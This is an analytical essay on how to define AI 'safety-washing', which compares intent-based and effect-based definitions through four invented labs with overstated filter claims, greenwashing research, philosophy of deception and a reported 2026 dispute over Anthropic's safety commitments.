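# Defining AI safety-washing: intent to deceive or failure to deliver

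## What safety-washing means and four cases to test definitions

Safety-washing, also spelled "safetywashing", means presenting AI work, products or organisations as reducing the risks of AI more than they do. These risks range from chatbots that help people commit crimes to advanced systems that escape human control. Critics usually accuse companies that build AI systems. They may object that a company presents an ordinary product improvement as safety research, or that it publicises its safety team while giving the team little say. People who use the word mean that such conduct is misleading in some way, but they disagree about whether anyone has to intend to mislead, and so about whether an honest company can be guilty of it.

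### From hotel towels to AI companies

The word "safety-washing" is modeled on "greenwashing", which means presenting a company or product as better for the environment than it is. The American environmentalist Jay Westerveld coined "greenwashing" in 1986, in an essay on hotels that asked guests to reuse towels to help the environment. Reusing towels also cut the hotels' laundry bills. *Scrubbing out the greenwash*, by the journalist Oh, places the story at a resort in Fiji that was expanding fast with little regard for its surroundings, and traces the word to a play on whitewash and laundry.

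The towel notice, the founding example of greenwashing, made a true claim, since washing fewer towels does save water and energy. Westerveld objected to the hotel's reason for asking, and to the flattering impression guests got of a business that otherwise made little effort. *Defining Greenwashing* (Spaniol, Danilova-Jensen and colleagues, 2024) quotes him as defining the practice as a "method of increasing profits" in place of genuine environmental activity. Many later definitions also include motive. Scientific American's *Corporations Should Mean What They Say on Sustainability* describes greenwashing as the promotion of a green image where a company makes "no sincere effort" to earn it, and *Defining Greenwashing* reduces 79 scholarly definitions to six requirements, one of which is deceptive intent. But insincerity and falsehood are separate faults. Only insincerity is clearly present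 in the towel case, and a hotel with the best intentions can still print false claims.

Adam Scholl (2022) applied the idea to AI in *Safetywashing*, a short post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. He was probably not the first to use the word. A commenter remembered hearing it often in AI ethics circles in 2018, mostly on Twitter, and Scholl replied that he had searched before writing and found little. Still, the post is an early written definition. It starts with the example of the oil company Chevron, which owns a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California, spends little on its upkeep, and has spent many millions on television advertisements about it. Scholl warns that the figures come from a book hostile to Chevron and says he confirmed only that the preserve and the advertisements exist. He expected similar behavior in AI. As money and attention flowed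 into alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want of them, more people would have a reason to "misleadingly portray themselves or their projects as more alignment-friendly than they are".

The key word is "misleadingly", which may describe what the speaker intends or only what the listener comes to believe. A signpost that the wind has turned round misleads drivers, though nobody intended it to. Scholl grants that the most central examples of greenwashing involve deception, but he is sure that some of the towel signs are "put up by people who earnestly care". So a sincere hotel manager can apparently put up a greenwashing sign. Scholl finds the sign suspect because he guesses that hotels might care less about wasted water if utilities cost less, and that Chevron might care less about butterflies if environmental regulation cost less. Someone can seem sincere, even to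 himself, and still care less when the costs fall.

Scholl's one example from AI has the same ambiguity. A newly launched company aimed to train AI models to use every API in the world (an API is an interface through which one program operates another) and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl guessed that the project would do more harm than good to safety. He added in a footnote that he had spoken to nobody at the company, knew its plans only from its website, and might be missing something, so he was judging the claim without evidence about the people making it. In the comments, though, he offered a half-joking test for judging the people, which is to ask whether someone who professes concern about alignment seems to hope you will react like the sea mammals in an old DuPont advertisement, which dance to Beethoven's "Ode to Joy" to celebrate the release of double-hulled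 oil tankers. Applying this test requires guessing what the speaker hopes for.

Lizka Vaintrob wrote the other early definition in *Beware safety-washing*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 13 January 2023. She had drafted it before she noticed Scholl's. She defines safety-washing as misleading people into thinking that certain products or practices are safe, or that safety is a big priority for a company, when this is not so. The clause about priorities extends the definition to claims that are harder to check. Anyone with access can test whether a product is safe, but whether safety is a priority depends partly on budgets and authority, which leave records, and partly on what the people in charge want. A critic may therefore need to know what those people want just to say whether the claim is true.

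Vaintrob's list of tactics also does not settle whether safety-washing requires intent to deceive. A company might choose whichever approach to safety suits it best, say "safety" when it means some other public good, such as a chatbot that avoids hateful remarks, or show off a safety team that has no power. She introduces the list with companies that "might want to overstate" their focus on safety, which sounds deliberate, but a manager can use each of these tactics in good faith. People often find convenient approaches convincing, and someone who works on preventing hateful chatbot remarks may believe that such remarks are the main danger.

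Research papers have used the word just as loosely. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that organisations "may mislead others into believing" that they are making substantial progress on risk. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) refers in one place to advances in general ability that people misrepresent as safety progress, and in another to techniques that they misconstrue as safety research. Misrepresenting is something a speaker does, while misconstruing is a mistake that either the speaker or the listener can make.

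### The parts of a washing charge

Any charge of washing has up to five parts. Someone makes a claim, in words or by showing something off. An audience believes it. The speaker benefits from being believed. There is a claim gap, the difference between the risk reduction the claim signals and what the speaker delivers. Finally, the speaker has some state of mind, such as knowledge, ignorance, carelessness or a wish to deceive.

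A recent dispute shows how these parts occur together. On 18 November 2026, a day before Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq, the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a statement titled "MisAnthropic" against the company, which makes the Claude models. The claim at issue, as Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports the statement, is Anthropic's reputation as a developer that puts safety first. The audience is investors, employees and the public, and the benefit is their confidence in a company that the stock offering valued at about $1.5 trillion. The gap, according to the signatories, is that in February Anthropic removed from its safety policy a commitment to pause development on its own if its safety measures were inadequate. They also allege that it worked to weaken AI bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight.

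The company's state of mind is harder to establish. The statement describes the company as trying to accumulate power in the name of the greater good, which is a claim about purpose, but the evidence concerns conduct. If the lobbying allegation is true, it is some evidence of insincerity, since the company would have worked against the kind of rules it praised. The dropped commitment is weaker evidence, because a company can let its audience down without having lied, by making a promise sincerely and abandoning it years later under pressure from competitors.

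The audience for safety-washing can include people inside the field. One commenter under Scholl's post suggested that it helps ease the discomfort of researchers who make AI systems more capable. Another described leaving a well-paid job for a trainee post on AI policy at the European Parliament. He realised there that he had chosen work that looked like a contribution to AI safety, but that he had only a strained account of how it would lead to safe AI. He thought most of the people he met in the field were making similar errors. In cases like his, the person making the claim is among those it misleads, so a definition that requires intent to deceive would not apply.

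Four definitions of safety-washing are in play, and they differ in which of the parts they require. On the *intent-based definition*, a safety claim is safety-washing only if someone makes it in order to deceive. On the *effect-based definition*, work is safety-washing if it signals risk reduction that it does not deliver, whatever its authors believed. Between them lie two others. One turns on *indifference*, the state of mind of a person who makes a claim without caring whether it is true; the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called this bullshit. The *incentive-based definition* covers work that what pays the organisation explains better than concern about risk does, even if nobody is lying. All four need a claim, and all four need somebody to whom the speaker addresses it. The rest varies, if one takes each definition at its word:

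| Definition | Must the audience believe the claim? | Must the speaker benefit? | Must there be a claim gap? | Required state of mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent-based | No; the speaker must want it to | No | No | An aim to deceive |
| Effect-based | No, but the claim must signal risk reduction to it | No | Yes | None |
| Indifference | No | No | No | Unconcern about whether the claim is true |
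| Incentive-based | No | Yes, and the benefit must explain the work better than concern about risk does | No | None; the people involved may be sincere |

The column on benefit may surprise readers, since Westerveld's complaint was about profit. Only the incentive-based definition requires a benefit. Most real accusers do assume one, and that is the usual reason for suspecting intent. But people can also deceive the public about a dangerous system out of vanity or to spare a colleague embarrassment.

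### Four invented labs

Disputed facts make real cases hard to use for comparing definitions, so the four companies below are invented. Each sells a chatbot and has built a filter meant to catch harmful requests, such as a request for help making a weapon, before the chatbot answers them. All four publish the same sentence: "Our filter blocks 99 of every 100 harmful requests."

Lab A has tested its filter properly and knows that it blocks 60. It publishes 99 because it wants people to believe 99.

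Lab B never tested its filter. Somebody wrote the number into the announcement and nobody asked where it came from. The filter blocks 60.

Lab C did run a test, but it was flawed. For example, its staff might have written harmful requests bluntly, while real users disguise theirs. The filter blocked 99 percent of harmful requests in the test, and everyone at Lab C believes that figure, but the filter actually blocks 60 percent.

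Lab D thinks its filter is useless. It announces the filter to mislead the public and picks 99 because the number sounds good. By luck, the filter does block 99.

A reader of the announcement expects one harmful request in 100 to reach the chatbot. At Labs A, B and C, 40 in 100 do. The claim gap, measured in blocked requests per 100, is 39 at each of these labs and zero at Lab D.

| Lab | What the lab believes | Actually blocked, per 100 | Claim gap | Safety-washing by intent? | Safety-washing by effect? |
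|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | It blocks 60 | 60 | 39 | Yes | Yes |
| B | Nothing either way | 60 | 39 | No | Yes |
| C | It blocks 99 | 60 | 39 | No | Yes |
| D | It is useless | 99 | 0 | Yes | No |

Under the intent-based definition, labs A and D are safety-washing, because both publish a number they do not believe in order to make others believe it. Lab D's luck makes no difference, since the definition concerns why a lab makes a claim, not how well the filter performs. Lab C made a mistake in good faith. Lab B was careless, but it was not trying to make anyone believe a particular falsehood.

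Under the effect-based definition, labs A, B and C are safety-washing, because their announcements signal a protection that their users do not have. The users are equally exposed in all three cases. Lab D does not count, because its users get what it promised them.

So the two definitions agree only about Lab A, and each has a result that is hard to accept. Under the effect-based definition, the honest staff of Lab C engaged in safety-washing, a term that strongly suggests fraud, but the managers of Lab D, who set out to fool the public, did not. Under the intent-based definition, Labs B and C did no safety-washing, although 40 of every 100 harmful requests got past filters that were supposed to stop all but one.

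Lab B is also the natural case for a definition based on indifference, since it neither believed nor disbelieved its number. The incentive-based definition cannot sort the four labs unless we also know why each lab did what it did. It would cover Lab C if the staff stopped checking their test as soon as it gave a number that the sales department liked, but not if they were unlucky in designing the test.

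### Accusing a person or describing a claim

The choice between intent and effect changes what it means to say that a lab safety-washes. Under the intent definition, saying this of Lab A accuses somebody there of deception and gives others a reason to distrust that person's later announcements. The same warning is sound for Lab D even though its filter works, because its next filter may not. Under the effect definition, saying that Lab C safety-washes means that its claimed figure of 99 should be 60, and that the lab ought to correct the figure or improve the filter. This doesn't imply that anyone at Lab C is less trustworthy, although the public should ask for a better test next time.

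Different evidence supports the two statements. An outsider with access to the filter can send it a few thousand harmful requests and count what gets through. That will separate Lab D from the other three, but it won't distinguish A, B and C, whose filters perform identically. To tell those three apart, the outsider would need internal test results, messages or a witness. Lab C can completely answer an accusation of deceit by publishing the records of its flawed test, but those records don't change the gap of 39. Lab D can let anyone test its filter, and every test will make the lab look honest.

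Using one word for both statements causes confusion. A critic tests Lab C's filter, finds that it stops 60 requests in every 100, and writes that the lab is safety-washing. The critic is right in the effect-based sense, but many readers will understand the word as it is used in the stories about hotels and oil companies and wrongly conclude that Lab C's staff lied. The confusion can also help a company. Lab C's managers may truthfully reply that they meant every word, and a reader who thinks safety-washing requires deceit will then dismiss the criticism, even though the filter still lets through 40 requests in every 100.

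## Defining safety-washing by intent to deceive

On the intent-based definition, a speaker safety-washes if and only if the speaker presents work, a product or an organisation to other people with the aim of making them believe that it reduces AI risk more than the speaker thinks it does. At Lab A, the difference between what the lab wants its audience to believe and what it believes itself is 39 blocked requests in every 100. At Lab D, which thinks its filter is useless, the difference is 99. At Lab C there is no difference, because its managers believed what they said, so Lab C did not safety-wash under this definition.

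### Lying, misleading and deceiving

Philosophers were debating how to define lying and deception long before anyone talked of safety-washing. James Mahon surveys their proposals in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008). On what he calls the traditional definition, to lie is to make a statement to another person that you believe is false, intending that person to believe it is true. The statement doesn't have to be false, and nobody has to believe it. A child who falsely says that she has no homework has lied even if her listener doesn't believe her. The statement can also be addressed to a general audience, so a company can lie in an advertisement.

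Unlike lying, deceiving has to succeed. On the traditional definition, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that you know or believe to be false. It does not require words. Someone who wears a police uniform without being a police officer makes no statement, and so tells no lie, but can deceive passers-by. Many philosophers use "deceive" only for intentional cases and "mislead" for causing false beliefs deliberately or by accident.

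A speaker can also deceive with true statements, which philosophers call paltering. In one of Mahon's examples, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers truthfully that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for the past two weeks, but she went out with him the night before. A lab could do the same by announcing that its filter blocked 99 of every 100 requests for bomb-making instructions, when it knows that the filter misses most harmful requests of other kinds. A company that shows off a safety team with no power may also say nothing false. If safety-washing required a lie, cases like these would not count, although they are among the things critics complain about most often. The intent-based definition therefore requires an attempt to deceive, whether or not it involves a lie.

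The table sorts the four labs by these distinctions, on the assumption that readers believe the announcements.

| Lab | Does it lie? | Does it try to deceive? | Do readers get a false belief about the filter? | Does it deceive them about the filter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Disputed | No | Yes | No |
| C | No | No | Yes | No |
| D | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Some philosophers deny that lying requires an intention to deceive. Thomas Carson imagines a student who tells a dean that he did not cheat. The student knows that the dean knows he cheated, but also that the dean punishes only those who confess. Carson counts this as a lie, although the student isn't trying to fool anyone. Similarly, an executive who signs a statement that safety is the company's first priority, and expects no reader to take it seriously, may be lying on Carson's view. But she isn't safety-washing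 on the intent-based definition, because she doesn't aim to make anyone believe the statement.

### Purpose, knowledge and recklessness

People use "intent" for several states of mind. Lab A acts with purpose because it aims to mislead readers. Suppose another lab discovers just before a launch that a figure printed in its leaflet as 99 should be 60. Reprinting would take a week, so the managers ship the leaflet as it is. They don't want to mislead customers, but they know customers will believe the number. They act with knowledge but without purpose. If they only suspected that the figure was wrong and published it anyway, they would be reckless. Lab B was reckless if whoever approved its announcement noticed that the number had no source, and merely careless if nobody noticed.

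Read strictly, the intent-based definition covers only people who aim to deceive, so it excludes the managers who shipped the leaflet. That is hard to defend, because they knew exactly what their customers would come to believe. Counting knowledge also has a precedent. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mahon discusses a definition of lying by Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan under which, strictly speaking, the speaker foresees the deception but need not intend it.

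Recklessness is more contested. Carson holds that a speaker who does not believe a statement to be true can be lying even without believing it to be false, and Seana Shiffrin agrees that people lie when they flatly assert things they have no view on. This is why the table marks Lab B as disputed. Philosophers also disagree about whether a reckless speaker can deceive. If Michael has no idea what condition a bridge is in and convinces Gertrude that it is safe when it is dangerous, some say that he has deceived her. Such cases are raised as an objection to the traditional definition of deceiving, but Mahon does not find the objection compelling. Fraud law often treats recklessness as enough, but a definition of safety-washing that did so would no longer require an aim to deceive, and it would cover much of what Frankfurt called bullshit.

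### The argument for requiring intent

The argument for requiring intent has three premises: calling something safety-washing blames somebody for it, nobody deserves blame without a guilty mind, and people who sincerely try to make AI safer and fail must not be punished for it. If all three hold, the argument goes, the term should apply only where someone means to deceive.

The first premise is true of ordinary use, since "whitewash" in its figurative sense means to cover up something blameworthy. Scholars rarely include blame in their definitions, though. Koch and Denner (2025) collected 646 definitions of greenwashing from 332 journal articles and found that only 4.2 percent describe it as unfair, unethical or similar. But people can use a word to accuse someone even if its definition doesn't mention blame. Most philosophers treat the wrongness of lying as a further claim about lying, not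 as part of the word's meaning, and "liar" is still an insult. A careful writer could cancel the accusation by adding that the lab made an honest mistake, but many readers would still hear one.

The second premise is the weakest. We blame a driver who hits a cyclist while reading her phone, even though she did not see the cyclist or mean to hurt anybody, because she should have been looking. Similarly, Lab B can deserve blame for publishing a safety figure that nobody had checked. So the premise holds only if a "guilty mind" includes carelessness. In that case, Lab C would escape blame if its staff tested as well as anyone could reasonably expect, but Lab B would not.

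The third premise is that if critics use the same word for Lab C as for Lab A, a lab that tests its filter and publishes the result runs a risk that a silent lab avoids. Spaniol and colleagues describe a version of this problem with green claims, warning that loose accusations could lead consumers to assume that every firm greenwashes and then to stop caring about the accusations, which would relieve the pressure on firms and regulators. Some companies already keep quiet about environmental work they have done, a practice researchers call greenhushing. An AI lab that did the same would withhold test results, which outsiders depend on for much of what they know about its models. But critics can protect Lab C without changing any definition, by writing that its figure is wrong and that they have no evidence of dishonesty.

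The three premises make a good case that safety-washing should involve some fault, but the argument needs something else to show that this fault must be deceit.

### Intent in the definitions of greenwashing

One possible reason to define safety-washing by intent is usage, since the term inherits its meaning from greenwashing. Spaniol and colleagues' definition of greenwashing requires intent to deceive, an environmental claim, a private firm that makes it, a product or service on sale, a lack of substantiation and the pursuit of a competitive advantage. They collected 79 definitions, starting with a search of Google Scholar and the Royal Danish Library for the exact phrase "define greenwashing as". This gave 164 results, or 124 after they removed duplicates and texts they could not retrieve. They then dropped texts that mentioned greenwashing without defining it, only quoted someone else's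 definition or lacked peer review, and followed citations to further definitions.

They counted words across all 79 definitions together, rather than how many definitions mention intent, and sorted the frequent words into categories. The category "deceptive" became the requirement of intent. In it, "misleading" occurs 19 times, "selective" and "symbolic" 11 times each, and "deceptive" seven times. "Deliberate" or "deliberately" occurs nine times, so at most nine definitions, or 11 percent, can contain either word. No form of the word "intent" reached the four mentions needed to enter their list.

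Koch and Denner found that 11.1 percent of their 646 definitions explicitly mention intention, most often with "deliberate" or "intentional". Another 72.4 percent use some word for deceptiveness, such as "misleading" or "false", but Koch and Denner coded this separately. For example, they did not mark the definition "the act of misleading consumers regarding the environmental benefits of a product or service" as mentioning intention. The two studies differ mainly over "misleading", which Spaniol and colleagues treat as a sign of intent. Koch and Denner's coding is safer, because people also mislead by accident. Spaniol and colleagues describe their word count as an aid and say they settled the categories through discussion and logical argument.

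More definitions mention a purpose than mention intention. Koch and Denner found a purpose in 38.4 percent of definitions, usually the wish for a good image. But a hotel manager who believes in his towel sign can want a good image without wanting to deceive anyone. Koch and Denner's own proposed definition leaves intent out. The literature therefore gives weak support for requiring intent. Peter Seele and Lucia Gatti, whom Spaniol and colleagues quote, complain that definitions overemphasise the intention to mislead and neglect unjust accusations.

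Spaniol and colleagues turned their six requirements into a diagnostic flowchart for researchers, firms and regulators. An accuser has grounds for an accusation only if a claim meets all six. For the step on deception, they advise the accuser to compare the firm's statements with its actions before asking about deceit. They list tactics to look for, such as hiding unfavourable information, contradicting earlier statements or shifting blame, and signs of good faith, such as full disclosure and openness to outside audits.

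In their guidance on intent, Spaniol and colleagues also presume that rational companies know whether they can back up their statements, so an unsupported statement is "intentional embellishment, or at least corrigible". This presumption is correct for Lab A, but it treats Lab B's carelessness as deceit. Lab C's test records may protect it at first, but an outsider who finds that the filter blocks 60 requests and presumes that the lab knew this would be wrong. The presumption suits firms that can easily measure what they claim, such as a hotel with a water meter, but a lab testing a filter has to guess how strangers will phrase their requests.

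### Inferring intent from outside

Critics of the intent-based definition object that outsiders cannot apply it because they cannot see a company's intentions. Outsiders cannot distinguish Labs A, B and C by testing their filters, so a critic must either accuse a lab of safety-washing on a guess or stay silent, which benefits Lab A.

Defenders can reply that what a word means is a separate question from how we find out whether it applies. Murder requires intent, and jurors infer intent from what the accused did. Critics of AI labs can look for the same kind of evidence. Lab A may have an internal report from before the announcement that gives the figure as 60, or it may have told its insurer 60 and the public 99.

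Spaniol and colleagues remark that an unsupported statement is at least corrigible, which suggests that any outsider can send the lab the evidence and see how it responds. An honest Lab C will correct its figure or openly dispute the critic's test. If its managers accept the evidence but leave the old figure on the website, they know that it is misleading readers. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mahon reports several definitions under which intentionally keeping someone in a false belief counts as deception. This evidence concerns only the lab's intent after it receives the critic's letter, so it does not show that the original announcement was dishonest.

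The reply succeeds as a defence of what the word means. But journalists and rival researchers usually can't force a company to hand over documents, as a court can. Under the intent-based definition, most people who want to accuse a lab of safety-washing will therefore lack the evidence to do so responsibly, even in many cases where the accusation is true.

### Whose intent counts in a company

A company's knowledge and intentions are divided among its employees. Suppose an engineer finds that a filter blocks 60 requests in 100 and tells her manager, who reports only that the results were good. A copywriter remembers a figure of 99 from an earlier version of the filter and puts it in the announcement, and the chief executive, who has heard no other figure, approves it. The engineer and her manager know the measured figure but have no part in publishing the announcement, which the copywriter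 and the chief executive believe is accurate.

One answer is to drop the charge unless some individual knew the truth and still let the figure be released. This is simple and fair to the staff, but it favours large organisations, because the more a company divides its work, the less likely any one employee is to know enough to lie.

List and Pettit (2011) argue in *Group agency* that some groups are agents in their own right, over and above their members. They draw on social choice theory, the study of how groups combine individual opinions into collective ones. A group's view can differ from the view of most of its members. Suppose three managers must decide whether the figure of 99 is sound, and they agree that it is if the staff ran the test correctly and the test requests resembled real ones. The first manager accepts both conditions. The second thinks the staff ran the test correctly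 but the requests were unrealistic. The third thinks the requests were realistic but the staff made errors. Two of the three managers accept each condition, but two of the three reject the figure. If the lab's rule is to vote on the conditions and accept whatever follows, its official view is that 99 is sound, although most of its managers disagree.

In a case like this, it makes sense to distinguish the lab's beliefs from its managers' beliefs, because the lab has a procedure for reaching a view and acts on the result. It can make sense to speak of the lab's aims for the same reason. Not every collection of people qualifies. Champagne (2012) notes in a review of the book that much depends on how the group combines its members' attitudes and actions. A company with a board and an approval process is a plausible candidate, but the AI industry as a whole is not, so someone who accuses the whole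 industry of safety-washing in the intent-based sense can only mean particular firms or people in it.

Philosophers disagree about what gives a group its beliefs, and Jennifer Lackey ties them more closely to individuals. According to a review of *The Epistemology of Groups* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she holds that a group believes something only if a significant percentage of its operative members, roughly those with a say, believe it and their reasons fit together coherently. On her account, it is doubtful that the lab with the three managers believes its own figure, since only one of them does. She also holds that a group can lie when none of its members lies. If she is right, a critic could accuse a large company of lying without showing that any employee lied.

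*On group lies and lying to oneself* (2023), a comment on Lackey's book, raises the worry that her account as a whole may also let groups escape the charge of lying. In the example of the engineer and the copywriter, if the company's operative members are the executives and the figure of 60 never reached them, then the company did not believe 60 and so did not lie when it published 99.

The objection that companies can't have intentions therefore fails for any company with settled ways of forming views and acting on them. The intent-based definition is still hard to apply to a company, because a critic must pick one of several competing theories of corporate intent and then learn how that company makes its decisions.

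### Firms that avoid finding out

A lab that suspects its filter is poor could also create the engineer's situation on purpose. If it runs a test and gets 60, it must either publish 60 or do what Lab A did. If it skips the test and publishes 99, there is no contrary result for a critic to find. A company that wants both a high number and a clean reputation therefore does best not to test. On this objection, the intent-based definition gives firms a reason to avoid measurements that would protect their users.

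The best reply is that this lab does intend to deceive. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entries on the subject, such as Mahon's survey, include the idea that asserting something involves more than uttering a sentence. Charles Fried held that the speaker also implicitly assures the audience that the statement is true. A manager who cancels a test to keep the figure of 99 knows that she has no grounds for such an assurance, and she wants readers to think that she has. She also expects the true figure to be lower than 99, so she is trying to make readers believe in more protection than she believes in herself. That meets the definition without adding recklessness to it.

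The reply does not apply to Lab B, where nobody thought of running a test, so there was none to cancel. Lab B's ignorance was not deliberate, so the definition did not encourage it. Still, a firm that does not routinely ask where its numbers come from will escape the charge of safety-washing more easily than a firm with a testing team and a full archive, and the users of Lab B's filter are no safer than those of Lab A's.

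### Lab D and attempts that fail

Lab D's case closely resembles one in Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which Fascist guards ask a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, where his comrade Ramon Gris is hiding. Ibbieta believes Gris is with his cousins, so to mislead the guards he says Gris is in the cemetery. But Gris has moved to the cemetery, and the guards arrest him there. On the traditional definition Ibbieta lied, although his statement was true and he did not deceive the guards about where Gris was. Lab D lied in the same way. Philosophers who think a lie must be false would say that neither of them lied.

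An attempt at safety-washing can fail because the audience sees through it, as when Lab A publishes its figure and nobody believes it. We should still call this safety-washing. The people who accuse a company of safety-washing are usually the ones it has not fooled, and it would be odd if their accusation became false once everyone agreed with them.

At Lab D the attempt to deceive fails because the claim is true. The definition still counts Lab D as safety-washing, but here that answer is less convincing. Someone who sneaks out of a restaurant with an umbrella he believes is another customer's, and finds at home that it is his own, has been dishonest but hasn't stolen anything. Likewise, Lab D tried to safety-wash and failed by luck, because its filter reduces risk as much as the announcement promised. The lab did deceive its readers about one thing, since they believe it has confidence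 in its figure and it has none.

The requirements of Spaniol and colleagues do not settle the case either. Under them, a claim is unsubstantiated if the firm cannot document that it is valid. Lab D could not have done so on the day of the announcement, and it meant to deceive, so its claim would seem to count as safety-washing. But Spaniol and colleagues also treat words such as "false" as marks of an unsubstantiated claim, and Lab D's claim was true. A single outside test would also supply the missing documentation.

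A defender of the intent-based definition could accept the verdict on Lab D by adding a condition that the work must also reduce risk less than the speaker wants people to believe. Only Lab A would then count as safety-washing, while Lab D would have attempted it. A critic would have to test the filter as well as show what the managers intended.

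## Defining safety-washing by the gap between claim and result

The effect-based definition leaves out what the people behind a claim believed, and it comes down to a subtraction:

Claim gap = risk reduction signalled − risk reduction delivered

Any gap above zero counts as safety-washing. For Labs A, B and C the gap is 99 − 60 = 39 points, and for Lab D it is 99 − 99 = 0. A lab that announced 60 for a filter that blocks 99 would have a gap of −39 and would also mislead its customers, but by underselling itself, as companies do when they keep quiet about their environmental work.

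The amount signalled is what the audience would reasonably take from the claim, which can be more than the words state. Koch and Denner describe a company that advertises bags of recycled ocean plastic without mentioning that the zips and clasps are made of ordinary materials. The advertisement may be accurate about the main material, but a buyer expects a greener bag than she gets. Critics can abuse this standard by reading too much into a modest announcement, so a fair critic states what she takes a claim to promise before she measures anything.

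### Broken promises and empty ones

A claim gap can open because a company breaks its promise, or because it keeps the promise but the promised work does little to reduce risk. Suppose a company announces that outside experts will test every new model before release, and the public takes this to mean that the tests will catch 8 of every 10 serious faults. The tests actually catch 3 in 10. The company also tests only two of every three models, so if faults are equally common in all its models, it catches 2 in 10. The gap is 6 faults in every 10. One of the six comes from the broken promise. The other five come from the tests being less effective than the public assumed, and would remain even if the company tested every model.

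Broken promises are easier to prove because a critic can compare the company's words with its conduct, but a changed promise is not always a broken one. *Silent Revision* (2026) compares versions of the safety frameworks in which AI developers say how they will handle dangerous models. In Anthropic's framework, a commitment to pause became a commitment to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". Anthropic also removed a commitment on deleting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The company had announced that it was giving up hard unilateral commitments in general, but it did not mention this one. A clearly announced change lowers what the public expects, so the gap need not grow, but people keep relying on a protection that was removed without notice.

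Published frameworks show what developers claim, but not the results needed to measure the gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn from risk management standards. It cautioned that published documents alone could not show whether companies act on their commitments, and that a company with fewer public commitments might have stronger internal processes. A developer with a thin framework and careful staff could have a negative gap, meaning it does more than it claims, while one that ignored an excellent framework would have a large positive gap.

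An empty safety promise can be hard to expose because the product may do what its maker announced. A filter advertised as stopping 99% of harmful requests could stop 99 requests for insults to send to a neighbour and let through one asking how to make a pathogen spread faster. Safety engineers usually define risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it is, as Fearnley and Habli (2025) explain in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*. By that measure, the filter would leave most of the risk in place.

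To show that a kept promise reduced no risk, a critic must also know what would have happened without the promised measure. If a chatbot would have refused 55 of the 60 requests that a filter blocks, the filter stops only five more. A lab can test this by switching the filter off. Nobody can run that test on a research programme meant to prevent a catastrophe that has never occurred, yet the company can truthfully say it is running the programme it announced.

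Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, think it is common to substitute activity for results in this way. They argue that safety claims about large language models became acceptable less because of what the available tools can do than because of the practices developers built around them. One such tool is red teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its flaws. They say these practices support the commercial development of systems whose trustworthiness developers can test only imperfectly and cannot guarantee. A lab can do all the red teaming it advertised and still leave its audience with more confidence than the exercise justifies.

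### Process and outcome in definitions of greenwashing

The effect-based definition has support in the literature on greenwashing. In December 2023, Koch and Denner searched five academic databases for the single word "greenwashing", which returned 1,923 articles. They took 646 definitions from the peer-reviewed articles in English that define the term. They distinguish process-oriented definitions, which describe a deceptive practice, from outcome-oriented definitions, which describe a mismatch between what an organisation says and what it does.

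Koch and Denner conclude that a majority of the definitions are process-oriented and more than a third focus on outcomes, with some overlap between the two groups. On the process side, most definitions mention deceptiveness, and 65.3 percent name a form of communication, such as claims or advertising. On the outcome side, 38.9 percent describe a gap between claims and practice. Some use a word such as "discrepancy" (16.4 percent of all definitions), others imply the gap through phrases such as "promise more environmental benefit than they deliver" (32.1 percent), and some do both.

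Explicit mentions of intention are much rarer. Koch and Denner had two coders code 30 of the articles twice, three weeks apart. Agreement was 0.92 for both the gap and intention, on a scale where 1 is perfect, so careless coding is unlikely to explain the difference. Koch and Denner report that scholars still debate whether greenwashing requires intent. Some use the term only where an organisation clearly means to mislead, while others accept that greenwashing can arise from "honest mistakes" or incomplete information.

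They side with the second group, defining greenwashing as "a discrepancy between environmental communication and actual environmental practices" in which organisations portray themselves, their products or their processes as greener than they are. The discrepancy arises through false, vague, irrelevant or selective information. The definition leaves out intent. It also specifies the direction of the mismatch, which they say earlier definitions rarely did.

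This is close to the claim gap, but Koch and Denner compare words with practices, while the claim gap compares words with results. Applied to AI, their definition plainly covers a company that skips the tests it promised. It covers a company that runs useless tests only if "greener than they are" is read as a claim about effects. Their count is also a limited guide to what "safety-washing" ought to mean, because it includes only academic definitions in English and they doubt that a single definitive definition is desirable.

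Some AI researchers already use the word without reference to motive. *Safety Washing*, a proposal for auditing language models, uses it to mean the systematic overestimation of a model's safety by current evaluations. This goes further than the effect-based definition because it does not clearly require anyone to make a claim. By this definition, an industry that relied on poor tests could be safety-washing even if every company reported its scores accurately.

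### The argument for ignoring motive

The main argument for the effect-based definition is that the public suffers the same harm whatever the motive. A school that relied on the figure of 99 to choose a chatbot for its pupils, or a legislator who relied on it to decide that no new rule was needed, made the same mistake whether the figure came from Lab A, B or C.

The argument is sound for past harm but weaker for future harm, because Lab C's managers will probably fix the filter once someone shows them the flaw in their test, while Lab A's managers already know about the problem.

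Defenders also point out that outsiders can check results by testing a filter themselves. Suppose a critic sends it 1,000 harmful requests and it blocks 600. The sampling error is about three points either way, so chance cannot explain the difference from the advertised 99 percent, but the critic's choice of requests can. If her requests are much harder to detect than those of real users, she may make Lab C's mistake in reverse and measure 60 percent for a filter that blocks 99 percent in practice.

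### Whether anyone can measure the reduction

A critic can count blocked requests, but much of what companies say about AI risk can't be checked by counting. A commenter on Vaintrob's post argued that we can look at a company's carbon emissions or how it treats its animals, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so it is very hard to say objectively that a company is getting it wrong. He feared that "safety-washing" would become a "bludgeon" against anyone who disagreed with the accuser about the best approach.

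Vaintrob accepted the worry about bludgeons, but doubted that people know the right approach to climate or humane farming as well as the comment implied. Her reply narrows the contrast with AI safety but doesn't remove it. An accountant can estimate a firm's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it burns, but nobody has a comparable measure of the chance that an AI system escapes human control.

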